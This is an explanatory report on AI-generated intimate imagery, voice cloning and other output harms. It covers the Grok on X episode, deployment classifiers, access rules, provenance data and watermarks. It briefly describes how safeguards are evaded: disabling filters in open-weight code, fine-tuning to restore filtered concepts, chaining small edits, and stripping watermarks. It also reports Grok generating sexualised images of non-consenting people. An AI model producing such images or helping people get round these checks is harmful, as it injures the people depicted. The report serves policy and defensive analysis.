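# Reducing harm from generative AI outputs through deployment checks, platform reporting and removal, and other recourse

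## How an AI output comes to harm someone, and who can step in

Most of the images, video, audio and text that generative AI systems produce harm nobody. Some do cause harm, including sexual images of real people, cloned voices that fraudsters can use in phone calls, and false statements about people named in a chatbot's answer. Developers can try to build models that do not produce such material. Other companies that handle or profit from an output can also act, as can regulators and courts.

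A model is a trained program that turns a request into an output. Most people use one through a generating service, which is the app, website or chat window around the model. The service's operator can check requests and outputs without changing the model. A hosting platform is a service where users post or share content, whether a person or an AI made it. The model, the generating service and the hosting platform often belong to three different companies, each of which controls only its own part.

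The best-studied of these harms is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual or nude images of a person made or shared without that person's consent. Synthetic NCII is NCII that AI makes or alters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. That figure excludes people who have not found out. Most targets are women and girls.

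### One picture, from request to discovery

Suppose a male student wants a nude picture of a classmate. She is not a public figure, and he has never used an image model. Before 2022, he would probably not have made one, because a convincing fake took time and skill with photo-editing software (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*). Now he needs only a nudify tool, an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. He can find one through an advertisement, a search engine or an app store.

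The person making the image also needs a photograph of the target. A yearbook portrait or a social media post is enough, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the forum 4chan, found that a single picture is enough for video too, because image-to-video models animate it directly and nobody has to train a model on the target's face first.

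He uploads the photograph, perhaps pays by card, and has the fake within minutes. So far it exists only on his phone and on the service's computers. Then he posts it to a group chat. Some members save it. One uploads it to a public site, where a search for her name may turn it up, and she may well find out after everyone else.

A complaints procedure is of little use to someone who would be exposed further by complaining. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), an interview study, describes a 23-year-old student, given the pseudonym Riya, whose peers circulated sexually explicit images with her manipulated face. The images reached her friends and relatives. She came under pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. Riya wanted legal help, but she did not expect the police to identify anyone and feared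 that a complaint would bring press attention and retaliation.

### Who could have acted

Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred primary sources to map the technologies behind synthetic NCII. They identified 11 categories of technology and grouped them into five roles. The right-hand column below applies their map to the student's picture.

| Role | Technologies | What their operators could do |
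|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, generative models, generative interfaces | Leave sexual material out of the training data; refuse the request; hold back the output |
| Distribution | Distribution channels, such as social networks and dedicated deepfake sites | Remove the picture after a report; look for copies |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Drop the page from search results; refuse the tool's advertisements; delist the app |
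| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms, critical service providers (web hosting, domain names, sign-in) | Take down models built for the purpose; stop serving the tool |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Refuse the tool's payments |

A payment firm does not handle the picture, so it cannot remove it. It can make the tool unprofitable by refusing to process its payments, but this protects future students more than the one already harmed.

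The map sorts technologies but doesn't estimate how much abuse depends on each. It also has gaps where nobody has traced the connections. Ding and colleagues point out that advertising for nudify tools mentions generative AI but doesn't specify the model. A victim therefore has little means of tracing an image to the developer, which may matter in court. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports a federal lawsuit by more than a dozen parents and their daughters over hundreds of explicit images of at least 59 schoolgirls. The defendants are the girls' private school and several unnamed AI companies.

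Regulators and courts, which are not on the map, can compel the companies on it to act. In the United States they have mostly pursued individuals. Ding and colleagues found that only five of 63 state laws on synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) explicitly target technology companies. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025, which requires covered platforms to remove reported NCII within 48 hours, covers only distribution. Laws that cover the tools used to make NCII apply different tests. Tennessee's test is what a tool's makers designed it for, while Arkansas's is what people have used it for. A nudify tool that nobody has used yet could therefore be covered by Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's.

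### Why changing the model is not enough

If the model could not make the picture, none of these companies would need to step in. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort restrictions into three layers: control of the training data, changes to the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or internal representations, and guardrails on the finished system's inputs and outputs. The first two are model-level measures, and the third is system-level. In a wider sense, everything that platforms and payment firms do afterwards is also system-level.

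Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, because the model lacks the context that makes a use harmful. Their main example is the phishing email, which reads like any other email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an exception, but changed their position after a reader objected. A model can't tell from a request whether the person pictured consented, so it can refuse NCII only by refusing all intimate imagery. They and many developers accept that restriction, whereas refusing to write any email would be absurd. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) remains an exception for them, because the content is wrong however it is used and consent is not at issue.

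It can be hard to tell from an image whether the person depicted consented to it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined public conversations with Grok, the chatbot that xAI has built into the social network X, and confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok supplied it. In 57 of these, the user wrote as though they were the person depicted; in the other 1,469, the request concerned someone else. Most were therefore probably non-consensual, but the researchers could not establish this for any single case, even with the conversation and the available images in front of them. Many requests also looked harmless on their own, such as those for a shorter hem, a different fabric or another camera angle. About three quarters of the conversations combined two or more types of edit, and a filter that looks for explicit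 words would miss much of this.

Open-weight models make the problem harder because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the models, run them privately and alter them. Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter for sexual content, but users could switch the filter off by editing the code that runs the model. Users can also fine-tune such a model by training it further on pictures of their choice. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM, and techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models remain immature.

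Harm also depends on what people do with the file. A couple may make an intimate picture together and keep it, but posting the same picture in a class group chat is abuse. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) rightly counts non-consensual creation as abuse in itself, but Riya's images reached her family because they were shared.

### The case for starting with the model

Ding and Suresh are also among those who want more effort to prevent harmful images from being created. Removal puts the work on victims, many of whom cannot bear to do it, while the tools keep producing new images. If a model cannot produce such images, no one has to report or remove them later.

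The best evidence that filtering training data can work comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions on loosely filtered web data that included pornography, then filtered out adult content for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai, a site where people share models and images, for three explicit terms. They found at least 179,345 results for the 1.x versions and 128 for 2.x. They found more than 300,000 for SDXL, a 2023 successor that the company appears to have trained on sexual content again.

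The gap is enormous, but changes in architecture or in users' tastes may explain part of it, as Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge. The searches also counted sexual content of every kind, consensual or not. The numbers show that people who wanted sexual images avoided 2.x, but not that fewer such images were made overall, since the 1.x versions stayed available. Filtering also doesn't always work. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered the training data of its open-weight video model Wan, yet Cui and colleagues attribute 70.7% of the videos of non-celebrities in their 4chan data to Wan.

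In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing all children from the training pictures so that a model cannot combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. They tried more than 20 automated ways of finding children in a dataset. The best found 94%, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions. They then trained models on filtered data and tried to make them produce pictures of a child wearing glasses, a lawful stand-in for CSAM.

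Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of attempts an abuser needs. If one prompt succeeds with probability *r*, then *n* independent prompts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A prompt that works one time in five has about an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Against the filtered models, at most 12 prompts were enough to get the forbidden picture with high probability, although the children in it looked at least six years older. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children brought the number of prompts back to roughly that of an unfiltered model, and fine-tuning could restore the concept even after perfect filtering. Filtering also made the models worse at generating images of playgrounds and young women. They conclude that current child filtering gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

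These findings conflict less than they seem to. Creţu and colleagues model an abuser who keeps trying. Kamachee and colleagues consider a broader group that includes many teenagers with few technical skills, and they argue that obstacles deter many people in such a group even when a determined person can get past them. They cite research on piracy, where removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Sharing weakens this argument because one skilled user can fine-tune a filtered model and upload the result, leaving unskilled users with no obstacle. Filtering an open-weight model therefore hinders them only as long as the sites that distribute models refuse the altered versions.

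In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. For sexual imagery, the case for putting safeguards in the model is strongest when the developer keeps the weights private and is willing to refuse all nudity. Nudify tools meet neither condition, since their operators want the output.

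### When making and posting become one act

The student's classmate had to find a tool, get a photograph, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere else, and each step took some effort. Fontana and colleagues describe these four steps as the usual route to synthetic NCII. Grok on X combines them. A user replies to a photograph a woman has posted and asks Grok to alter her clothes in it. Grok posts the altered picture in the same public thread, so the user doesn't have to get the photograph from elsewhere or publish the fake separately.

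Users exploited this on a large scale in December 2025. Private people were among the targets even after X announced restrictions. They made up 22.7% of the people depicted in the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected in February and March 2026. That share is rough, because a model categorized the targets and its labels matched those of human reviewers only 52% of the time.

Merging the chatbot with the platform also gives one operator more control. That operator has the photograph, the request and the surrounding conversation before anything appears, and can withhold the post. The operator of a separate nudify site has no reason to withhold the picture, and a separate hosting platform receives it without the request or conversation. But restricting the chatbot on the platform doesn't necessarily restrict access to the model. Ding and colleagues note that when X limited the public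 chatbot to paying subscribers, non-subscribers could still reach the same image generator through Grok's website and app.

### What a harmed person can obtain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places such measures along a chain that runs from the development of an AI capability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. Once a capability is available, society can make harmful use harder or less attractive (avoidance), keep that use from doing harm (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). The paper counts punishment as avoidance, even though it comes late in the chain, because the threat of it deters harmful use.

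For the student, the options come down to these:

- Prevention keeps the picture from coming into being, or from reaching anyone.
- Removal takes a copy offline. It does not reach the phones of people who have saved one.
- Correction withdraws or replaces a false claim, and works best when it reaches those who believed it.
- Appeal lets someone contest a decision about content. She may need it if a platform rejects her report, and another user may need it if a platform wrongly takes down a lawful picture.
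- Compensation pays for losses that removal cannot undo, such as an interrupted degree.

Recourse means whatever a person can obtain after being wronged by an AI output or a platform's decision.

Which of these helps most depends on how the output causes harm. Sexual imagery calls for removal and for blocking reposted copies. A label saying the picture is fake does little, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real. Many nudify tools already label their outputs as fake, and Ding and Suresh cite a study in which such labels did not make pornographic deepfakes seem any less wrong to the public.

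Impersonation depends on someone believing it. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to ask a bank to authorise a transfer, a reliable warning that the voice is synthetic can stop the fraud. Once the bank has sent the money, deleting the recording does little, and the victim needs the bank to stop or refund the payment.

When a chatbot makes a false statement about a named person, there may be no post to report. The chatbot can give the same false answer to many people in separate private conversations, in different words each time. Deleting one conversation does not prevent the claim from appearing in others, so the person named needs the company to change what its service produces, and perhaps also a public correction or damages.

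## Checking requests and outputs before anything is released

The operator of a generative AI service can stop a harmful output at several points in the deployment pipeline, the steps between a user's request and the release of an output.

### The pipeline, step by step

Access rules come first and determine who may use a feature and which features exist. An operator can require a login, a payment or proof of age, close the service in some countries, or decline to offer edits to photographs of real people. Applying these rules doesn't require judging individual requests, so they are predictable and inexpensive to run, but they also shut out harmless users.

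Next, the operator checks the request by running the user's words through a classifier, a program that sorts requests, images or text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Classifiers usually return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the service refuses. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more legitimate requests. Refusing a request at this point saves the computing needed to generate a picture, but it may be hard to tell from the words alone what the picture will show.

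If the user uploads a photograph, the operator needs to check that too. A request to swap a dress for a swimsuit is unremarkable if the picture shows a shop mannequin but could be harmful if it shows a classmate. Image classifiers can estimate whether a photograph contains a real person, whether that person looks like a child, and how much clothing they are wearing. Operators can also compare faces with a list of public figures, but this doesn't protect private individuals such as the classmate.

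In many chatbots, a language model reads the request first and passes instructions to an image generator, so the language model can decline before the generator starts.

The output check examines the finished picture, so it can catch a sexual image that came from an innocent-sounding request. For video, the operator can check a selection of frames and a transcript of the speech. Text is harder to check because chatbots usually display a reply as the model produces it. The operator must either check fragments or make the user wait for the full reply.

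Finally, the service releases the output, refuses the request, or holds the case for a person to review. Explaining a refusal helps legitimate users rephrase their requests, but it also helps abusers do so.

Checking both the request and the output catches more abuse than either check alone. If the request check misses 20% of abuse and the output check misses 10%, together they miss 2%, provided their errors are unrelated. In practice the errors overlap, since a borderline picture tends to come from a borderline request. Using two checks also increases wrongful refusals. If each blocks 1% of legitimate requests, together they can block almost 2%.

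OpenAI's September 2025 system card for the video model Sora 2, which describes the product's risks and safeguards, gives figures for a pipeline of this kind. The company tested all the safeguards together on prompts it had gathered by deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs. For sexual content involving a person's likeness, the safeguards stopped about 98% of violating material and wrongly refused about 2% of acceptable requests. For sexual content without a likeness, the figures were about 96% and 4%. OpenAI wrote the policy, chose the test cases and decided which answers were correct, so its rates are hard to compare with another company's. The rates also do not measure how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use, where the mix of requests is different.

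### Edits that add up

A user who edits a picture in several steps can reach a result that the service would have refused as a single request. Suppose the operator scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how much it sexualises the picture, and refuses any edit that scores 0.5 or more. Four edits that score 0.2 each will all pass. If the operator compares the final picture with the original photograph, the change might score 0.8 and be refused.

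Most of the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed combined edits in this way. Checking each message separately leaves out the starting point. Checking only the final picture does too, and can miss the abuse if the service normally allows pictures of that kind. A picture of a woman in a swimsuit could be a holiday photograph. The evidence of abuse is the difference between that picture and the uploaded one, which showed her wearing a suit in an office.

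The operator therefore has to keep the original photograph and the earlier requests, and judge the latest output against both. This takes more computing and requires keeping private conversations for longer. It can also lead to wrongful refusals, for instance when a clothing retailer edits pictures of a consenting fashion model. Still, a rule based on the total change from the original is easier to defend than a growing list of forbidden words.

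Word lists can block some abusive requests. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, examined 1,625 requests to alter pictures of people that users sent to Grok on X within one hour on 7 January 2026. More than half contained similar or repeated phrases with no purpose beyond nudification and degradation, and an operator could have blocked those immediately with a word list. But the researchers collected the requests by searching for keywords, which favours repetitive wording, so the true proportion was probably lower.

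### What a 95% catch rate means

A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how often its blocks are correct unless the rate of abuse is also known. As an illustration, a service might receive 1,000,000 requests and use a classifier that catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | 3% of requests abusive | 0.1% of requests abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 30,000 | 1,000 |
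| Abusive requests caught | 28,500 | 950 |
| Abusive requests missed | 1,500 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,700 | 9,990 |
| Share of blocks that are right | about 75% | about 9% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. In the second there are simply so many legitimate requests that 1% of them outnumber all the abusive ones. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are abusive, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then the share of blocks that are right is

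*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

At the rates above, if about 1% of requests are abusive, half of the blocked requests are abusive. If abuse is rarer than that, most blocks affect people who did nothing wrong.

The harm from wrongly blocking a request depends on what follows the block. Someone who wanted a picture for a school play and got a refusal has lost a minute. If the operator also bans accounts after a single flag, the same error rate becomes hard to justify. Operators can reduce wrongful blocks by passing flagged requests to a second, slower check. In the 0.1% case, a second classifier with the same rates and unrelated errors would confirm about 900 of the abusive requests and only about 100 of the legitimate ones, so about 90% of the remaining blocks would be right. However, the number of missed abusive requests would rise from 50 to about 98.

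Blocking is easier to justify when abuse is common. If a third of the requests to a feature are abusive, about 98% of the same classifier's blocks are correct. An operator in that position can't plausibly say that a filter would mostly hurt innocent users. Grok's operator may well have been in that position at the turn of 2026.

### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people generate adult content on Grok's website. Through December, more and more people asked Grok's public X account to undress women in photographs. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both xAI and X, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged.

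*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. There were more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

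The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualised, which scales to about 3 million of an estimated 4.6 million images. The two estimates conflict less than they appear to because CCDH covered two more days, included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

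CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture widen it further. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as CSAM. Some of the images surely were, but CCDH's definition of a sexualised image included swimwear, and legal definitions of CSAM vary by country. None of these counts measures consent, so they put only an upper limit on NCII of the kinds they cover. Judging by Fontana and colleagues' sample, though, most edits of real people were probably non-consensual.

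On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone app still generated pictures for non-subscribers. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new block did not cover the app or the website.

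AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, reports in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that simple, direct requests had until then been enough to get these images. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. The early failure is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of good classifiers, because the service was not refusing even plain requests.

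### What the fall on X can be credited to

The best before-and-after figures for those weeks come from AI Forensics, which collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 images made by Grok between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for any kind of content. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. An AI model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, though not necessarily in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10%.

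AI Forensics infers that X had put some safeguards in place, which is likely, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. X announced its block on edits of real people on 14 January, when the second measurement was already under way or finished. The block can explain the fall only if X had switched it on before announcing it, which is consistent with the wording of the announcement.

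The paywall had been in force for four or five days by then. It would reduce the number of images, but AI Forensics measured a share, which falls only if the remaining users ask for different things or are refused more often. Verified (paying) users accounted for 22% of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If that shift alone had brought the share below 10%, the share among verified users must already have been below 10%, and among everyone else about 65%, to give the earlier average of 53%. A gap that wide seems unlikely. AI Forensics could test it by splitting the December sample by account type.

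Demand may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to any filter. The fad had grown fourteenfold in nine days, but it had drawn two weeks of hostile coverage, and several governments had opened inquiries. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days earlier. Users who had joined in as a joke may have lost interest or begun to fear prosecution.

The samples also differ. AI Forensics gives no sample size for 13–14 January, and two days are a short window. Its first sample ended on 1 January, so it mostly predates the peak that the New York Times measured. The "minimal attire" category is also coarse. If Grok had begun to answer requests for bikinis with leotards, the share of images in that category could fall while Grok still made sexualised images of women without their consent.

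Grok's website and app offer a useful comparison because X's restrictions did not apply there, which makes them close to an unchanged version of the service. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, written for Euronews, that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity and that some showed people who appeared to be minors. People therefore still wanted such images, and xAI had not removed the ability to make them. The website and app are not a proper control group, however, because AI Forensics has no matching figure for the website in December and the conversations may not be typical of its users. When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, it refused with a message that xAI had blocked such images. A single refusal is weak evidence of a block, and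 a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is even weaker evidence.

So X probably did reduce the share of sexualised images on its platform within about two weeks by changing the service rather than the underlying model. How much each change contributed is unknown. There is a stronger case that safeguards on one way of accessing a model leave the other ways unchanged. Fontana and colleagues were still confirming new cases on X itself in February and March.

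In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Some may have dated from before the restrictions. If so, the website had failed to remove them, which is a different failure from making new ones.

### Where the investigations stand

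Canada's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, has gone furthest, finding in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken the federal privacy law for businesses. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that xAI launched its image generator in July 2025 but did not finish its privacy assessment of the tool until March 2026. The Office judged the companies' response to the deepfakes insufficient, which the companies disputed. It also records that they had added safeguards and promised more. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended suspending the tool until adequate safeguards existed. The companies refused, and CFJC Today reports that Dufresne has no power to compel them. Dufresne said there were fewer such images by then, but people could still find them on the platform.

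Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, prompted by Grok images. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that Ofcom then announced tests of X and Grok for February and March, using its own accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows the case still open, with no findings against X. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content. It had also found that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age, a fault that had little to do with the Grok images and that X fixed.

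Ofcom cannot act against xAI over illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with one another on the service, if they come from a web search, or if they are pornographic. In the last case, the service must check users' ages, but the Act's duties on illegal content don't apply. The same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own inquiry into X and xAI. The inquiry covers how they used personal data to build and run Grok, so it extends beyond what appears on X.

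The European Union's inquiry is based on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the inquiry on 26 January, and Vergnolle still treated it as undecided on 3 December. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of building Grok into the platform. Vergnolle reports that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission rejects that argument, a platform could avoid scrutiny of a chatbot by leaving it out of its report. Even if the Commission accepts it, the Act does not currently cover Grok's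 own website and app, as AI Forensics points out.

French prosecutors and California's attorney general have also opened investigations, and private plaintiffs have sued xAI. In the eleven months after the surge, X itself chose the measures that changed what Grok would produce on the platform, though it did so under pressure from regulators, governments and the public.

### Paywalls, country blocks, age checks and proof of consent

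These four access rules appear together in most accounts of the Grok episode, although they stop different people.

| Rule | Whom it stops | Whom it leaves free to abuse the service |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall | Casual users and people who don't want to be traced | Anyone willing to pay |
| Country block | Users in that country | Users elsewhere, whoever is in the picture |
| Age check | Children, if the check is real | Adults |
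| Proof of consent | Anyone who can't show that the person depicted agreed | People who can defeat or fake the proof |

The paywall on X angered many people because it turned the ability to degrade someone into a paid feature. AI Forensics and CIR both made this criticism, but CIR also saw a use for the paywall. Billing details make users easier to identify and make it harder for them to return after a ban, though paying in cryptocurrency weakens both effects. The risk of being identified may be enough to deter a student who would never put his name to a request. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after the paywall, but they don't say by how much. If a paywall is the only safeguard, the operator has a financial reason to tolerate the customers it was meant to deter.

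Country blocks are useful mainly for putting pressure on companies. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the companies announced or promised new safeguards. A block in Malaysia cannot protect a Malaysian woman whose photograph someone edits in Canada, and it also cuts off every lawful use. Ofcom would need a court order to have a site blocked in Britain and describes the bar as high, partly because of the effect on free expression.

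Age checks are meant to keep children from seeing or making pornography, which matters because some of the people misusing these tools are schoolchildren. They don't protect a woman from an adult who wants to alter her picture. When CIR looked in January, Grok's website did little to check users' ages, at most asking them to tick a box.

Requiring proof of consent most directly addresses the wrong of using someone's likeness without permission. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 with this requirement, it blocked uploads of photographs showing realistic people. A real person could appear in a video only by first recording themselves and choosing who might use their likeness, and they could withdraw that permission later. A similar rule on X would have placed little burden on legitimate users, since very few of the users in Fontana and colleagues' confirmed cases wrote as though the picture showed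 themselves. The drawback is that the operator has to collect recordings of people's faces, and people must trust it to protect those recordings.

A cruder rule, which would not need such recordings, is to let people edit only photographs they have posted themselves. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to somebody else's post. If X had applied this rule, it would have blocked the easiest way to edit someone else's photograph, although a user could still have posted another person's photograph as their own.

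Consent checks have a longer history with cloned voices, where the product is built around one identifiable person. A service can ask that person to read a set statement aloud, then either compare the voice with the recording it is about to copy or build the clone from the statement itself. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products to see whether its staff could copy a voice from publicly available audio without the speaker's consent. The products from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify had no technical safeguard that prevented this. They relied on users to declare, typically by ticking a box, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had added steps that made cloning without consent harder.

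A ticked box confirming consent lets the company blame the user afterwards, but it doesn't stop a fraudster who is already prepared to lie to a bank. Requiring a spoken statement is a real obstacle, but it also shuts out some of the people with the best reasons to want a voice clone. Someone who has lost their voice to illness can't read a sentence aloud, and a family that wants to recreate a dead relative's voice can't provide the statement either. Services that require live consent need a slower route for such cases, in which a person examines the evidence.

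## Marking outputs so that they can be recognised later

An operator that releases an output can still mark it so that a platform, a journalist or a bank can later recognise it as AI-made. The operator can attach a signed record to the file, hide a watermark in the content, or add a visible label.

### Signed provenance data

Provenance data records how a file came about. The main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe founded in 2019, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). Many products call the data Content Credentials. For an AI picture, the procedure has four steps:

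1. The generating service writes a record stating which tool made the picture and that the tool used AI.
2. It computes a short number from the picture's data and adds it to the record. Any change to the picture would give a different number.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and stores the signed record in the file.
4. A platform, or anyone with a free validation tool, recomputes the number and checks the signature against a list of trusted certificates. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

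The signature makes a record hard to forge, but anyone can delete the whole record. A screenshot creates a new file without it. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms may also lose the record when they re-encode uploads. Meta AI adds an entry to the file's metadata, following a standard from the press technology body IPTC (2026). This method is simpler, but the entry is just as easy to delete.

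Even an intact record describes only the file's history. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes that history from authenticity, meaning whether the content truthfully represents real events. A genuine photograph retouched with an AI tool may carry a record of AI use, and a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene.

### Hidden watermarks

Google's SynthID is the best-known hidden watermark. In a picture, it changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that Google's detector can recognise. The pattern is part of the picture, so a copy or a screenshot usually keeps it. Heavy editing, or redrawing the picture with another AI model, can weaken or destroy it.

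A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. In one simple scheme, a secret rule splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the service tilts the model's choices towards one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary text fall in the favoured half. If the share in watermarked text is 70%, ordinary writing would reach that share by chance about 6% of the time in a 20-word message, but less than once in a hundred million times in a 200-word one. Short texts therefore can't carry a reliable watermark. Thorough rewording also removes the watermark from long texts.

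Only someone with the matching detector can read a hidden watermark. Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the detector covers content from four companies and bars bulk queries. Opening a detector lets more people check content, but it also lets an abuser test edits until the watermark disappears.

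Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether marks survive on platforms by posting AI-made files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloading those they could. The platforms had removed most of the original marks, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise their companies' marks. This is consistent with watermarks surviving re-encoding better than metadata does.

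### Visible labels

A service that generates images can put a visible mark on them. Google's Gemini puts a small symbol in the corner, and Snapchat adds a ghost icon. A platform can also display a label with a post if the poster declares the content AI-made, the file carries a mark, or the platform's own software classifies the content as AI-made.

| Method | Who adds it | Who reads it | After a screenshot | After compression or re-upload |
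|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance data | Generating service, camera or editing program | Platforms and anyone with a validation tool | Lost | Often lost |
| Hidden watermark | Generating service | Anyone with the matching detector | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| Mark printed in the picture | Generating service or user | Any viewer | Survives unless cropped out | Survives |
| Platform label | Platform or poster | Viewers on that platform | Survives only if it is in the frame | Usually lost unless the next platform adds its own |

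Rijsbosch and colleagues tested four platforms and found that only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the file, where another platform could find it. Some labels are also easy to overlook because they appear only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. This was true of about 40% of the AI labels they found on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube.

### Files without a mark

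A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. The tool that made a fake may never have added a mark, someone may have removed it, or the detector may cover only other companies' tools. Suppose that 30% of fakes carry a detectable mark and that no real photographs do. If someone thinks a picture has a 50% chance of being fake, finding no mark should lower that estimate only to about 41%.

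A platform can check unmarked files with a classifier trained on examples of AI-made and human-made content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that look for marks in files. One of them, Pinterest, also runs classifiers on content without obvious markers. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove a label this system applied, but not one based on more reliable signals.

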